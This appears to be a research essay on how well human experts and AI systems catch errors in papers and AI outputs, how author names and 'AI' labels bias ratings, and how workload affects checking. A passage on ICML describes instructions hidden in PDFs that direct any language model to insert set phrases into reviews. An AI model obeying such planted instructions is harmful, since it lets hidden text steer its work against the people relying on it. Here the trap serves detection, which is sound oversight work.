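Schroter and colleagues tested whether training would help. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop, a second received a self-teaching package, and a third received no training. On the second paper, two to three months later, the self-taught group found 3.14 major errors on average, the workshop group 2.96 and the untrained group 2.13. By the third paper, about six months after that, the gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the reviewers' starting scores.

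Training therefore helped reviewers find about one more error in nine, but the gain was temporary. It had a clearer effect on verdicts, with 92% of the self-taught group recommending that the second paper be rejected, compared with 76% of the untrained group. But the trial included no sound papers, so training may have made reviewers harsher without making them better at telling good papers from bad. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of workshops, editors' feedback and mentoring, with a total of 616 reviewers, and found no effect on the quality of reviews. The trials' results varied considerably, so there may still be a modest benefit.

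Godlee and colleagues tested two other remedies, hiding the authors' names from some reviewers and asking some to sign their reports. The groups found 1.7 to 2.1 weaknesses on average, with no significant difference between them. Reviewers who did not know the authors' names found about as many weaknesses as those who did, but had about half the odds of recommending rejection. These results give a company little reason to expect that either remedy would help experts find more errors in AI outputs.

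### Whether the counts are too low

Schroter and colleagues suggest that some referees may have stopped listing faults once they had enough to reject the paper. This probably lowered the counts for referees who recommended rejection, but it cannot explain why the others found even fewer, since a referee who recommends acceptance has found no fatal flaw to stop at. How much early stopping matters also depends on what the expert's review is for. If an immunologist stops at the first fatal flaw in a trial design, the review is enough for a company that only wants to know whether to approve the design, but badly incomplete for one that wants a list of errors to fix or to train on.

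The journals also asked for ordinary reviews, and nobody told the referees to look for planted errors. They might have found more with a narrower request. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI models on papers with inserted errors, cites evidence that human reviewers judge each criterion less well when they have to judge several at once. Referees in the *BMJ* trial also spent only a little under two hours on a paper, and an expert with two days would presumably find more.

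The *BMJ* referees knew that they were in a study. Some searched for the papers, found that they came from published articles, and either assumed they must be good or looked harder for planted errors. One of Godlee and colleagues' five groups did not know it was being studied. That group and the otherwise identical group that did know found a combined average of 1.9 weaknesses, about the same as the other groups.

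Other features of the trials probably made referees look better than they are. Only 48% of the *BMJ* reviewers Schroter and colleagues approached took part, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer major errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 versus 2.67).

All three experiments used medical papers, and the *BMJ* papers covered topics such as medical records, which were nobody's specialty. Specialists might do better when reviewing work in their own field. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The little evidence on natural errors is no more encouraging. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomized trials.

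### AI systems on the same kind of task

In 2025, AI systems found errors about as poorly as referees did, or worse. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 91 errors from 83 papers. The papers' own authors had acknowledged every error, and each had led to a correction or a retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) built a similar test from 245 withdrawn papers. According to *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026), even the strongest models found "only a small fraction" of the errors in that test.

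Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested AI on 29 of the errors from Son and colleagues' study. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them. Their tool, which divides a paper into segments and has separate AI agents examine each one, found 89.7%. The rise from 21% to 90% overstates the progress, because Jayaram and colleagues kept only errors in equations and proofs and graded the answers less strictly. On errors of that type, o3 had already found 62.6% when given four attempts.

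The best AI systems of 2026 find about 70% to 80% of planted errors. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, report that OpenAIReview, an open-source reviewing program, found 71.6% across eight fields when running on GPT-5.5. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and GPT-5.5 on its own caught 71. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the best systems caught 70.6% of 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 81.1% of 180 in machine learning papers.

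None of these tests gave the same errors to human referees, so 70% versus the referees' 30% is a rough comparison. *Large Language Models Outdid People at Finding Methodological Errors in Clinical Studies* (Gomenyuk, 2026), a Russian-language news report, provides a closer one. It gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 99%.

AI reviewers also raise far more points than a person would. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers to catch those 71 errors. Some of the other comments may have identified real faults in the original papers, but Litvak did not check. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* measured false alarms on clean copies and found rates below 10% for most systems. Experience outside such tests has been worse. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, describes a project that used Claude Opus 5.5 to identify 872 "major errors" in astrophysics papers. The astrophysicist Paul Torrey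 checked a few of them in familiar papers and found that some were the AI's mistakes. That is too few to estimate an error rate, but each one took an astrophysicist's time to check.

### What a second and third referee add

An editor can also recruit more people. If each referee has the same probability p of catching an error, and one referee's miss makes another's no more likely, all k referees miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one catches it is therefore

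1 − (1 − p)^k

On the first *BMJ* paper, referees found an average of 2.58 of the 9 planted errors, so each referee had about a 0.29 chance of catching a given error. If referees catch errors independently at that rate, at least one of two referees would catch a given error 49% of the time. With three referees this rises to 64%, and with five to 82%. Getting above 90% would take seven.

These figures are upper limits, because some errors are harder than others for everyone. Suppose each referee has a 62% chance of catching each of three easy errors and a 12% chance of catching each of the other six. The average referee still finds 2.58 errors, but three referees together now find 53% of the errors instead of 64%, and seven find 73% instead of 91%. The extra referees mostly rediscover the easy errors. The chance that k referees all miss an error, (1 − p)^k, is a convex function of p, so its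 average over unequal errors is higher than its value at the average p.

If the editor picks referees at random, differences between them do not lower the figures in this way, but those differences are large. The number of major errors each referee found in the first paper had a standard deviation of 1.9. It would have been at most 1.4 if the referees had been equally able and had judged each error separately. Choosing referees who are good at finding errors could therefore help a lot.

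The AI tests show how far the formula can overshoot. The middle column applies it to each system's own detection rate.

| What the researchers pooled | Found if misses were independent | Actually found |
|---|---|---|
| Four runs of o3 (Son and colleagues) | 56% | 38% |
| OpenAIReview with six different models (Nguyen and colleagues) | 99% | 83% |
| Eleven AI systems (Litvak) | over 99.9% | 93% |

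All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system pointed out that it was missing. AI models learn from similar text, so they may be more likely than people to miss the same errors. But human referees also tend to miss the same errors, as the *BMJ* results on context suggest, and any reviewer, human or AI, may find a missing sentence harder to notice than a wrong one.

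### How much one expert will miss

Untrained referees in the three experiments found roughly a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The best guess is that a single expert who reads a long AI output in a few hours without assistance will miss about 70% of the serious errors, with a plausible range of 60% to 80%. Three experts working separately should together miss three to five out of every ten serious errors.

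The estimate is probably too pessimistic for narrow questions, such as whether a short proof is correct, and too optimistic for systems trained on the approval of similar experts. If unaided experts found more than half of the serious errors in long outputs, or fewer than 15%, that would show that the journal experiments are a poor guide.

The papers in the journal experiments had so many faults that a referee could miss most of them and still have grounds to reject the paper. In Godlee and colleagues' study, 84% of reviewers found at least one of the eight weaknesses. But a trial design from a capable AI system may contain only one serious error. The immunologist would then have about a 30% chance of finding it, and would probably approve the design if they missed it.

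## Whether a famous name changes the verdict

Referees may all favour well-known authors, and averaging their verdicts would not remove this shared bias. Researchers can test for it by showing referees the same work under different names.

### Published papers under unknown names

In 1982 the psychologists Peters and Ceci reported an experiment with 12 articles by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments. Each had appeared in a different leading journal 18 to 32 months earlier. Peters and Ceci replaced the authors and universities with invented ones, such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research", and resubmitted each article to the same journal. These journals let referees see authors' names. Three of the 38 editors and referees recognized a resubmission, which left nine articles for full review. The journals rejected eight of them, often citing serious flaws in the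 articles' methods.

Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any articles under the original names as a control, so nobody knows how many the journals would have rejected anyway. In *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, a commentary on the experiment, Armstrong (1982) pointed out that one acceptance in nine is not significantly different from the journals' usual acceptance rate of about 20%.

But an article that has already passed review should do better than a typical submission. At NeurIPS, each committee accepted about half of the papers that the other accepted. If the journals were equally consistent, they would accept at most one of nine articles about 2% of the time. If they accepted only a third of their own articles the second time, the figure would be 14%. Noise alone could therefore explain the result, but it is unlikely to. Armstrong also thought bias was the better explanation, and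 proposed repeating the experiment at journals that hide authors' names.

### Reviewers who could and could not see the authors

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes a controlled comparison at a conference on web search and data mining. The researchers randomly split the reviewers into two groups, only one of which could see authors' names and affiliations. Each of 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group.

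The researchers measured each paper's quality by the scores from reviewers who could not see the authors' names. They then estimated how much the authors' identity added to the odds that a reviewer who could see them would favour acceptance. A famous author, someone with at least 100 publications and three earlier papers at the conference, multiplied the odds by 1.63. An author from a top-50 university multiplied them by 1.58, and one from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook by 2.10. A paper that otherwise had a 25% chance of a favourable review would have a 35% chance with a famous author and a 41% chance with an author from one of the four companies.

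These estimates may be too high. The scores of two reviewers who could not see the names correlated at only 0.38, so their average is a poor measure of quality, with a reliability of about 0.55. If famous authors do write better papers, the average will reflect only part of the difference. Reviewers who could see the names may notice the rest in the text, and the statistical model will then include it in the estimated effect of the name.

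Reviewers also chose which papers to bid for. Those who could see the authors' names bid for 22% fewer papers and favoured papers from top institutions, so some may have picked a paper because they already admired the author's work. On the other hand, the papers themselves carried no names, so these reviewers had to look them up in the conference software, which may have weakened the effect.

### One paper by a Nobel laureate and a novice

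*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided having to measure quality by giving every referee the same paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, wrote that paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university who had 42. A finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review it. Each referee saw only Smith's name, only Inoua's name or no name. The paper was not online, so they could not look it up.

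The cleanest comparison uses 313 referees whose invitations named no author, because the name could not have influenced their decision to take part.

| Name on the paper | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 59% |

If referees' opinions of the paper follow a normal distribution, Smith's name raised them by about 0.7 standard deviations compared with no name, and Inoua's lowered them by about 0.4. Smith's name also made referees more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, although they could have judged this from the paper alone.

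The main weakness is that Huber and colleagues tested only one manuscript. Referees who saw no name were almost evenly split on whether to reject it, so a name could change the verdict more easily than it could for a clearly excellent or clearly bad paper. Also, few authors are as famous as Smith. But Tomkins and colleagues describe a similar result from an orthopaedics journal, where Okike and others sent reviewers a fabricated paper under the names of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Showing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable verdict by about 3.1, while Smith's name multiplied the odds of avoiding a "reject" by about 3.2.

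Inoua's disadvantage may also be smaller in practice. Referees who accepted an invitation that named Inoua were more lenient than those who accepted an anonymous one. Their verdicts on the paper under Inoua's name were no longer significantly worse than the verdicts on the anonymous paper.

### How a small bias can decide a case

A university's name seems to have less effect than a famous person's. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (Nielsen, Baker and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 4,147 scientists in six disciplines rated an abstract. Its author was listed at a high-status American university, a lower-status American one or a lower-status one elsewhere, and nothing else varied. Any effect on the ratings was probably smaller than 0.11 standard deviations. The raters had nothing at stake and read only an abstract, so real reviews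 might show more bias. But Rebecca Blank had earlier run an experiment with 1,498 real submissions to the *American Economic Review*, randomly assigning each to referees who could see the authors' names or to referees who couldn't. She also found no significant advantage for top universities when the names were visible.

Ward and colleagues attributed under 1% of the variation in ratings to bias, but that figure covers gender and national affiliation, not fame. A similarly low figure for fame would not show that the bias is harmless.

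Because few papers have a famous author, the name can explain little of the variance in review scores even if it greatly raises a paper's chance of acceptance. If a name adds b standard deviations to the scores of a fraction q of papers, it explains about q(1 − q)b² of the variance. Suppose 2% of papers have a famous author and the name adds 0.7 standard deviations. The name then explains just under 1% of the variance, but at a conference that accepts the top 23% of papers, it raises an average paper's chance of acceptance from 23% to 48%.

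If all the referees share such a bias, adding more of them gives it more influence on the verdict. Averaging three scores, each with a reliability of 0.34, reduces the scatter but not the 0.7 bias, so the same paper's chance of acceptance rises to 58%.

### When a name is evidence

A referee who pays attention to a name may be making a sensible inference. If an author's earlier papers were good, the next one probably is too, and a referee who has two hours to read it can't see everything. The best estimate of a paper's quality combines the referee's score with the average quality of that author's work:

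estimate = r × score + (1 − r) × author's average

Here r is the reliability of the score among papers by that author. If r is 0.34, the author's record should get about two-thirds of the weight. It should get less as r rises, and almost none when the referee can settle the question by checking, as with a short proof.

This holds only if the record is real and relevant to the paper, and if the decision counts it once. When three referees each adjust for an author's fame and the editor then adjusts again, the name gets too much weight. Huber and colleagues cannot show how much of the 0.7 was reasonable, because a referee who saw Smith's name did have some evidence that the paper was good. Tomkins and colleagues point out that using names may improve judgments overall while still putting equally good work by unknown authors at a disadvantage.

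Whether an expert overseeing AI should know the source of an output depends on how the company will use the rating. A company deciding whether to approve one trial design can reasonably consider how often the same system's earlier designs held up. If it is using immunologists' ratings to evaluate or train the system, the immunologists should not know which system wrote the design, because the system's reputation will otherwise influence their ratings.

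### Experts and the label "AI"

The label "AI" may affect expert judges as an unknown author's name affects peer reviewers, and the name of a leading model or company may affect them as a famous author's name does. Few experiments have tested this with expert judges, and the results are mixed.

The clearest penalty for using AI comes from software engineering. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,026 engineers evaluated the same piece of code. Those who believed that its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average. But engineers might think less of someone who used AI without thinking less of the code.

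Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, asked 43 licensed Swedish clinicians to rate answers to readers' letters without telling them who had written each answer. Mental health experts had written some of the answers for a newspaper column, and GPT-4 had written the others. The clinicians rated the AI answers as highly as the experts' on scientific quality and higher on two of three measures of empathy. They guessed the source correctly 45% of the time, which is close to chance. But answers they believed to be by an expert averaged 3.75 out of 5 for scientific quality, compared with 2.93 for answers they believed to be by AI.

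That gap is about 0.9 standard deviations, which is probably much more than a label would cause. Franke Föyen and colleagues did not assign the beliefs at random, so some clinicians may have concluded that a machine wrote an answer because they disliked it.

In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) found no such penalty. Machine learning experts rated three versions of a paper's abstract: one written by people, one written by a language model and one edited by a model. Readers who knew the source of each version rated all three higher than readers who had to guess, and most often chose the edited version. Not knowing the source made some readers suspicious even of human-written text.

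Studies of the general public are just as mixed. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who gave stories and poems lower ratings if they believed AI had written them. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people they were talking to an AI made little or no difference to how much the AI changed their opinions on a policy. The results may differ because people value human authorship for its own sake in a poem, but not in an argument about policy.

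In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) said they knew of no study that had changed only a paper's statement about AI use and measured the effect on human reviewers. They cite Sharma and others' analysis of real reviews, in which detectable AI text was associated with lower scores from human reviewers for weak papers but not for strong ones. The papers with detectable AI text may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

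### Fluency, length and confidence

Even with the label removed, the style of a text may influence a reader just as a name does. Armstrong's earlier work suggested that obscure writing gives an academic author more prestige. AI systems can produce polished prose on any subject, so polish is weaker evidence than it once was that the author understands the subject.

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked researchers and students to edit abstracts. When participants did not know the source, they made fewer changes to the AI-written abstracts, which they found more readable, although those with a PhD edited AI text more heavily. Other reviewers then voted on whether to accept the edited abstracts. According to Leysen and colleagues, these votes did not depend on whether the text was AI-generated. The AI abstracts' readability seems to have reduced editing without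 increasing acceptance.

Akpinar and colleagues report that readers judged quality largely by coherence, structure and a "human touch", but some also took fluency or word choice as a sign of AI. An expert who likes polished writing and distrusts AI may therefore rate a fluent answer either higher or lower. Formatting can also reveal the source, so Franke Föyen and colleagues removed bullet points from GPT-4's answers before showing them to clinicians.

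A preference for long or confident answers is harder to classify as a bias. A long answer may cover more of what matters, and a human expert who sounds certain may have good reason to be. But an AI system can easily produce both length and a confident tone, whereas a human author cannot gain a Nobel laureate's reputation at will. Style is therefore probably a more serious problem than fame once developers train AI systems on experts' ratings.

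### AI reviewers respond to labels too

Using an AI system as the judge does not reliably remove these effects. Leysen and colleagues cite two studies in which AI reviewers rated identical manuscripts higher when the authors came from prestigious institutions, and a third that did not find this effect. Scalene (2026), a newsletter on peer review, reports another test that varied prestige and the strength of a paper's assertions, but describes some of the test's prestige signals as too convoluted to resemble real use.

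Model names can also change an AI judge's scores. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Saraf and colleagues put true and false labels on texts by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The name "Claude" tended to raise scores and "Gemini" to lower them, whichever model had written the text.

The experiment by Leysen and colleagues is the most detailed on AI authorship. In 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, they replaced only the statement about AI use, then collected 23,652 reviews from six AI reviewers. Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference to the ratings. A statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, with the authors reviewing each step, significantly lowered the ratings of three reviewers. All six gave lower ratings when the statement credited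 AI with the whole paper.

They also simulated a conference that accepts the best 27.4% of papers. One reviewer, Jev, gives a probability for each possible rating. When they used its most likely rating, the share of previously accepted papers it rejected was 13 percentage points higher with the agent statement than in a repeat review. When they used the probability-weighted average of its ratings, the difference was 77 points. The average dropped by only 0.44 on a scale of 0 to 10, but many accepted papers were just above the cutoff.

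### What hiding the source should fix

When work is hard to check, experts will probably rate it about 0.2 standard deviations lower if it is labeled "AI" than if the same work is labeled "human expert", with a plausible range of 0 to 0.4. That would reduce a 50% chance of approval to about 42%. The estimate is well below the effect of Smith's name because most of the evidence on AI labels is weaker or mixed. The effect should be close to zero when the expert can check the answer conclusively. A leading model's name will probably raise ratings compared with an obscure model's, but there is too little evidence from human experts to say by how much.

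Leysen and colleagues note that an equal penalty on every output would not change their ranking. Experts at a company who rate only AI outputs would therefore approve too few of them but still rank them correctly. The AI label matters more when experts compare AI work with human work, and the model's name matters more when they compare rival systems.

Hiding the source should remove most of both effects if the experts can't recognize the author from the text. It works best when everyone has to do it, as in First Proof, a test of AI systems on research mathematics where submissions were anonymous. When a publisher of physics journals encouraged but didn't require authors to anonymize their papers, the more prestigious authors were less likely to do it, according to *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations*.

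Hiding the source should do little to help experts catch errors, given Godlee and colleagues' results. It should also do little to reduce disagreement, since the WSDM reviewers who could not see names still agreed poorly. Any shared preference for fluent or confident writing would remain too. The prediction would be wrong if randomly assigned "AI" labels raised experts' ratings of hard-to-check work, or lowered them by more than half a standard deviation.

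## What workload and fatigue do to reviewers

The referees in the planted-error experiments volunteered and read one paper at a time, but an expert whose job is to check AI outputs may have hundreds waiting. Complaints about overloaded reviewers tend to combine three separate claims: that a few people do most of the reviewing, that individual reviewers get worse with time or load, and that attention drops over a long session. There is good evidence that the work is unevenly shared, but much less that overwork makes reviews worse.

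### Who does the reviewing

Kovanis, Porcher and colleagues (2016), in *The Global Burden of Journal Peer Review in the Biomedical Literature*, modelled the supply and demand for reviews at biomedical journals. They estimated that the 1.1 million articles MEDLINE indexed in 2015 required about 9 million reviews by 1.8 million people. The reviews took an estimated 63.4 million hours, about seven hours each, and the busiest 5% of reviewers accounted for 30% of that time.

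In most versions of the model, the supply of reviewers exceeded demand, by 15% to 249% depending on who counted as a potential reviewer, while 20% of researchers did 69% to 94% of the reviews. The 94% is partly an artefact of the broadest definition, which gives 6.4 million potential reviewers for work that needed 1.8 million, so most of them had to be idle. The surplus depends on the assumption that potential reviewers would review as often as users of Publons, a website where people log their reviews. When Kovanis and colleagues used records from one journal instead, the strictest definition gave a large shortage.

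The imbalance also appears in journals' records. Petchey, Fox and Haddon (2014), in *Imbalance in Individual Researcher's Peer Review Activities*, compared the number of reviews researchers wrote for four ecology journals with the number their own submissions required. Between 20% and 52% of researchers, depending on the assumptions, wrote less than half as many reviews as their submissions required.

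Few people who decline an invitation to review blame the number of requests. *Reviewer Fatigue?* (Breuning, Backstrom and colleagues, 2015) found that just over a quarter of the scholars who answered an invitation from the *American Political Science Review* declined it. About 14% of those who declined, or roughly 4% of everyone who answered, said they had too many requests. Some others may have had the same reason without giving it. At four ecology journals, the share of invitations that produced a review fell from 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015, but the journals were not asking each person more often.

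A company that relies on a few willing experts should perhaps worry more about losing them than about tiring them. Djupe and Walker surveyed 637 political scientists in 2024 and found that the groups who had reviewed most in 2013 were now reviewing less.

### Whether reviewers get worse over the years

The main evidence comes from the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, the journal that sent out the fictitious migraine trial. Its editors rated each review from 1 to 5, and Michael Callaham and Charles McCulloch analysed nearly 15,000 of these ratings, covering about 1,500 reviewers from 1994 to 2008. Davis (2011) reports in *That Certain Age* that reviewers' ratings fell by about 0.04 points a year and that 92% of reviewers got worse. The pool's average stayed level because new reviewers scored higher than those they replaced.

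That decline is very slow. Earlier work had found that editors care about a difference of half a point. Retraction Watch's *Do peer reviewers get worse with experience* (2010) quotes the researchers' calculation that an average reviewer would take 12.5 years to fall that far. Only 3% of the reviewers who got worse would fall half a point in under five years.

The ratings also measured how useful an editor found a review, not how many errors it caught. One reader of Davis's article pointed out that a senior researcher who correctly dismisses a bad paper in a sentence would get a low score. The study followed reviewers over time but did not isolate the effect of workload. Callaham and McCulloch suggested both ageing and lost motivation as causes. In a comment on the Retraction Watch article, Callaham favoured motivation and admitted to being "just not willing to articulate all my concerns"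 in as much detail as before.

If motivation is the main cause, experts who rate similar AI outputs every week might show the same decline, perhaps sooner than journal reviewers who receive a paper every month or two. But that is a guess, and at the measured rate, the decline would be too small to notice over a one-year contract.

### Long sessions

To test whether attention drops during a session, researchers need reviewers who judge many items in a random order. *The Sequence Effect in Panel Decisions* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2021) analyses such a case, using 588 decisions by a five-person panel that chose which internal research projects to fund at a large professional services firm. The panel considered the projects in an order that depended on things like the applicant's surname.

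A project received a 23% smaller share of the money it requested if the panel had just funded the project before it. Towards the end of a meeting, the reduction was 55%. Criscuolo and colleagues attribute the increase to fatigue, but they inferred fatigue from the time in the meeting rather than measuring it. Late projects did not receive significantly less money overall, so the panel was not just getting harsher. It may have become more inclined to offset an approval by being stricter with the next project, either because it was tired or because it had already approved many projects that day.

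*Good to Go First?* found that experts judging written proposals for an innovation fund in Beijing gave lower scores to whichever one they read first. The penalty was large enough that a firm in the top tenth by total assets, if evaluated first, did no better than a firm in the bottom tenth evaluated later. Fatigue cannot explain a penalty on the first proposal. A more likely reason is that experts hold back high scores until they have other proposals to compare.

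Both studies measured funding decisions or scores, so neither shows that tired experts miss more errors. But they give a company good reason to shuffle AI outputs separately for each expert, so that no output is always first or always follows an excellent one.

### How machine learning conferences responded

Submissions have grown far more at machine learning conferences than at most journals. AAAI, a large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). In a social media post, Hiemstra (2026) put submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000 and shared a colleague's count that this was more than in all earlier years combined.

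AAAI tripled its program committee to 28,000 people, so submissions per member fell from about 1.6 to 1.0. This kind of growth may harm reviews more because reviewers are inexperienced than because they are overworked. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that when conferences require authors to review, reviewers' expertise becomes uneven and some senior researchers pass the work to students.

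Other conferences have tried to discourage submissions or to make authors share the work. IJCAI introduced a $100 fee, which it waives for authors who appear on only one paper. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, sets out ICML's rules for 2026. Authors must nominate a reviewer for every paper, and anyone with four or more papers must help run the review process. Reviewers who neglect their duties risk having their own papers rejected, and the best quarter of reviewers attend the conference free.

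Organisers have also used AI openly. ICLR 2027 gave authors private feedback from Google's Paper Assistant Tool before the deadline, and Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) promised in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that reviewers would not see it. AAAI added one labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers it sent out for full review. King and Worthington (2026) found in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews were better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct.

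Many reviewers used language models without permission. In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) trained a detector on reviews from 2021 and AI-written imitations, then ran it on reviews from later years. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares two detectors on reviews of about 600 papers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML's organisers tried to catch reviewers using language models by hiding instructions in each PDF that told any model to put two particular phrases in its review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous survey of reviewers at the same conference.

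| Source | Reviews or reviewers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Wang | ICLR reviews classed as AI-generated, 2022 | 0.1% |
| Shen and Wang | The same, 2024 | 7.3% |
| Shen and Wang | The same, 2025 | 20.0% |
| Shen and Wang | *Nature Communications* reviews classed as AI-generated, 2025 | 12.3% |
| *Sem-Detect* | ICLR 2026 reviews classed as fully AI-generated | 24% or 5%, depending on the detector |
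| Agarwal and colleagues | ICML 2026 reviews that broke a ban on AI and fell into the trap | about 1% |
| Dudík | ICML 2026 survey respondents under the ban who admitted using AI | 22.5% |

The two detectors gave different estimates of how many reviews AI wrote entirely, but their estimates of the share with at least some AI involvement were 56% and 66%. ICML's 1% is a minimum, because the trap caught only people who gave the PDF to a model and pasted in the result, and news of the trap had spread during the review period. The organisers rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the ban.

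ICML also randomly assigned some reviewers and papers to the ban or to a policy that allowed limited AI help. Dudík reports almost no difference in scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence. But more than a fifth of the respondents under the ban used AI anyway, which weakens the comparison. The looser policy also did not permit AI to write the review, so the experiment provides little evidence about reviews written entirely by AI.

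For a company that pays for expert judgment, the independence of such reviews may matter more than their quality. If three experts paste the same model's opinion into a form, the company has only one opinion but will take the agreement as a sign of reliability. If that model also wrote the output under review, the reviews provide almost no independent check.

### When faults are rare

Referees at selective journals expect to find problems because most of the papers they see have some. An expert checking a good AI system will mostly see correct work. That task is more like screening airport baggage or reading mammograms, where problems are rare. Psychologists have studied such searches in the laboratory.

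In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments in which trained radiologists and airport screeners showed the same effect.

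Inattention partly explains why people miss rare faults. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that were present in either 10% or 50% of trials, and traced most misses of the rare ones to drifting attention. But even an attentive expert has good reason to ignore weak suspicions when faults are rare. Suppose something looks wrong to an expert in 80% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones. These suspicions are correct 89% of the time if half of the outputs are faulty, but only about 7% of the time if 1% are faulty. In the second case, the expert soon learns that following them up usually wastes time.

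The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe's group later tried seven remedies, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to slow down. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people how they had done, though this also produced more false alarms. A company could do something similar by slipping outputs with known faults into the queue and showing experts which ones they missed, provided the planted faults look like real ones.

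A better AI system still leaves fewer faults undetected in total. Out of 1,000 outputs, a checker with Wolfe's miss rates would miss 35 of 500 faults (7%) when half the outputs are faulty, and 3 of 10 (30%) when 1% are. But a company relying on an old test in which half the outputs were faulty would expect its checkers to miss only 7% of the 10 faults, or 0.7, when they would actually miss 3, about four times as many.

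The effect may not be the same size for reviewers, because searching an image takes seconds and reading a trial design takes hours. An expert who rederives every step of a proof is also less likely to be misled by what they expect to find than one who skims for anything odd. But the planted-error experiments used papers with many errors, so they probably overstate how often an expert would catch an occasional one.

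### The hours that checking takes

The time available for each review is simple to calculate:

minutes per review = 60 × expert hours / (outputs × experts per output)

Suppose a company wants two experts to check each of 1,000 long AI outputs, and each review takes two hours, slightly more than the *BMJ* referees spent. The reviews would take 4,000 hours, which is about a year's work for two full-time experts, based on the 1,885-hour working year that Kovanis and colleagues use. If each review took the 4 to 5 hours they cite as typical for a journal, the company would need four or five full-time experts for the year.

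If output grows to 10,000 and the staff stays the same, each review gets 12 minutes. Keeping the two-hour standard would take 40,000 hours, or 21 full-time experts. Reviews of short items would be rushed too. The scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues spent about nine and a half minutes per criticism, and a tenfold increase would leave them less than a minute for each.

The effect of shorter reviews on the number of errors caught depends on how quickly experts find errors, and none of the planted-error experiments tested this by varying the review time. A simple model assumes that each extra minute cuts the chance of missing an error by the same proportion. If one expert finds 30% of serious errors in two hours, two experts working independently for two hours each would find 51%. With 12 minutes each, they would find 7%. The company could instead have two experts spend two hours each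 on a random tenth of the outputs. This would catch only 5% of all the serious errors, but it would give a better estimate of how common they are.

Sending experts the outputs most likely to be wrong could work better. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *READY or Not*, using AI agents that audited patient records and stated how confident they were. Two systems were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But for agent and clinician together to reach 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and only 29.6% of the second's. Even at the lower rate, experts would have to review 2,960 of 10,000 outputs, about three times the original 1,000. Selecting cases this way should also make faults more common among the outputs experts read, but they would not see the mistakes the system was confident about.

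### What heavier loads should do

If an expert spends nine-tenths less time on each long output, the share of serious errors they find will probably fall by about three-quarters, and plausibly by anywhere from half to nine-tenths. This drop is smaller than the simple model predicts because some errors are obvious enough to catch in a quick read. The share will almost certainly fall, but the size of the drop is mostly a guess.

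If experts spend the same time on each item, a long queue or a year of service should make little difference to how many errors they find. This prediction deserves only moderate confidence because the studies of long service and long sessions measured editors' ratings and funding decisions rather than errors found.

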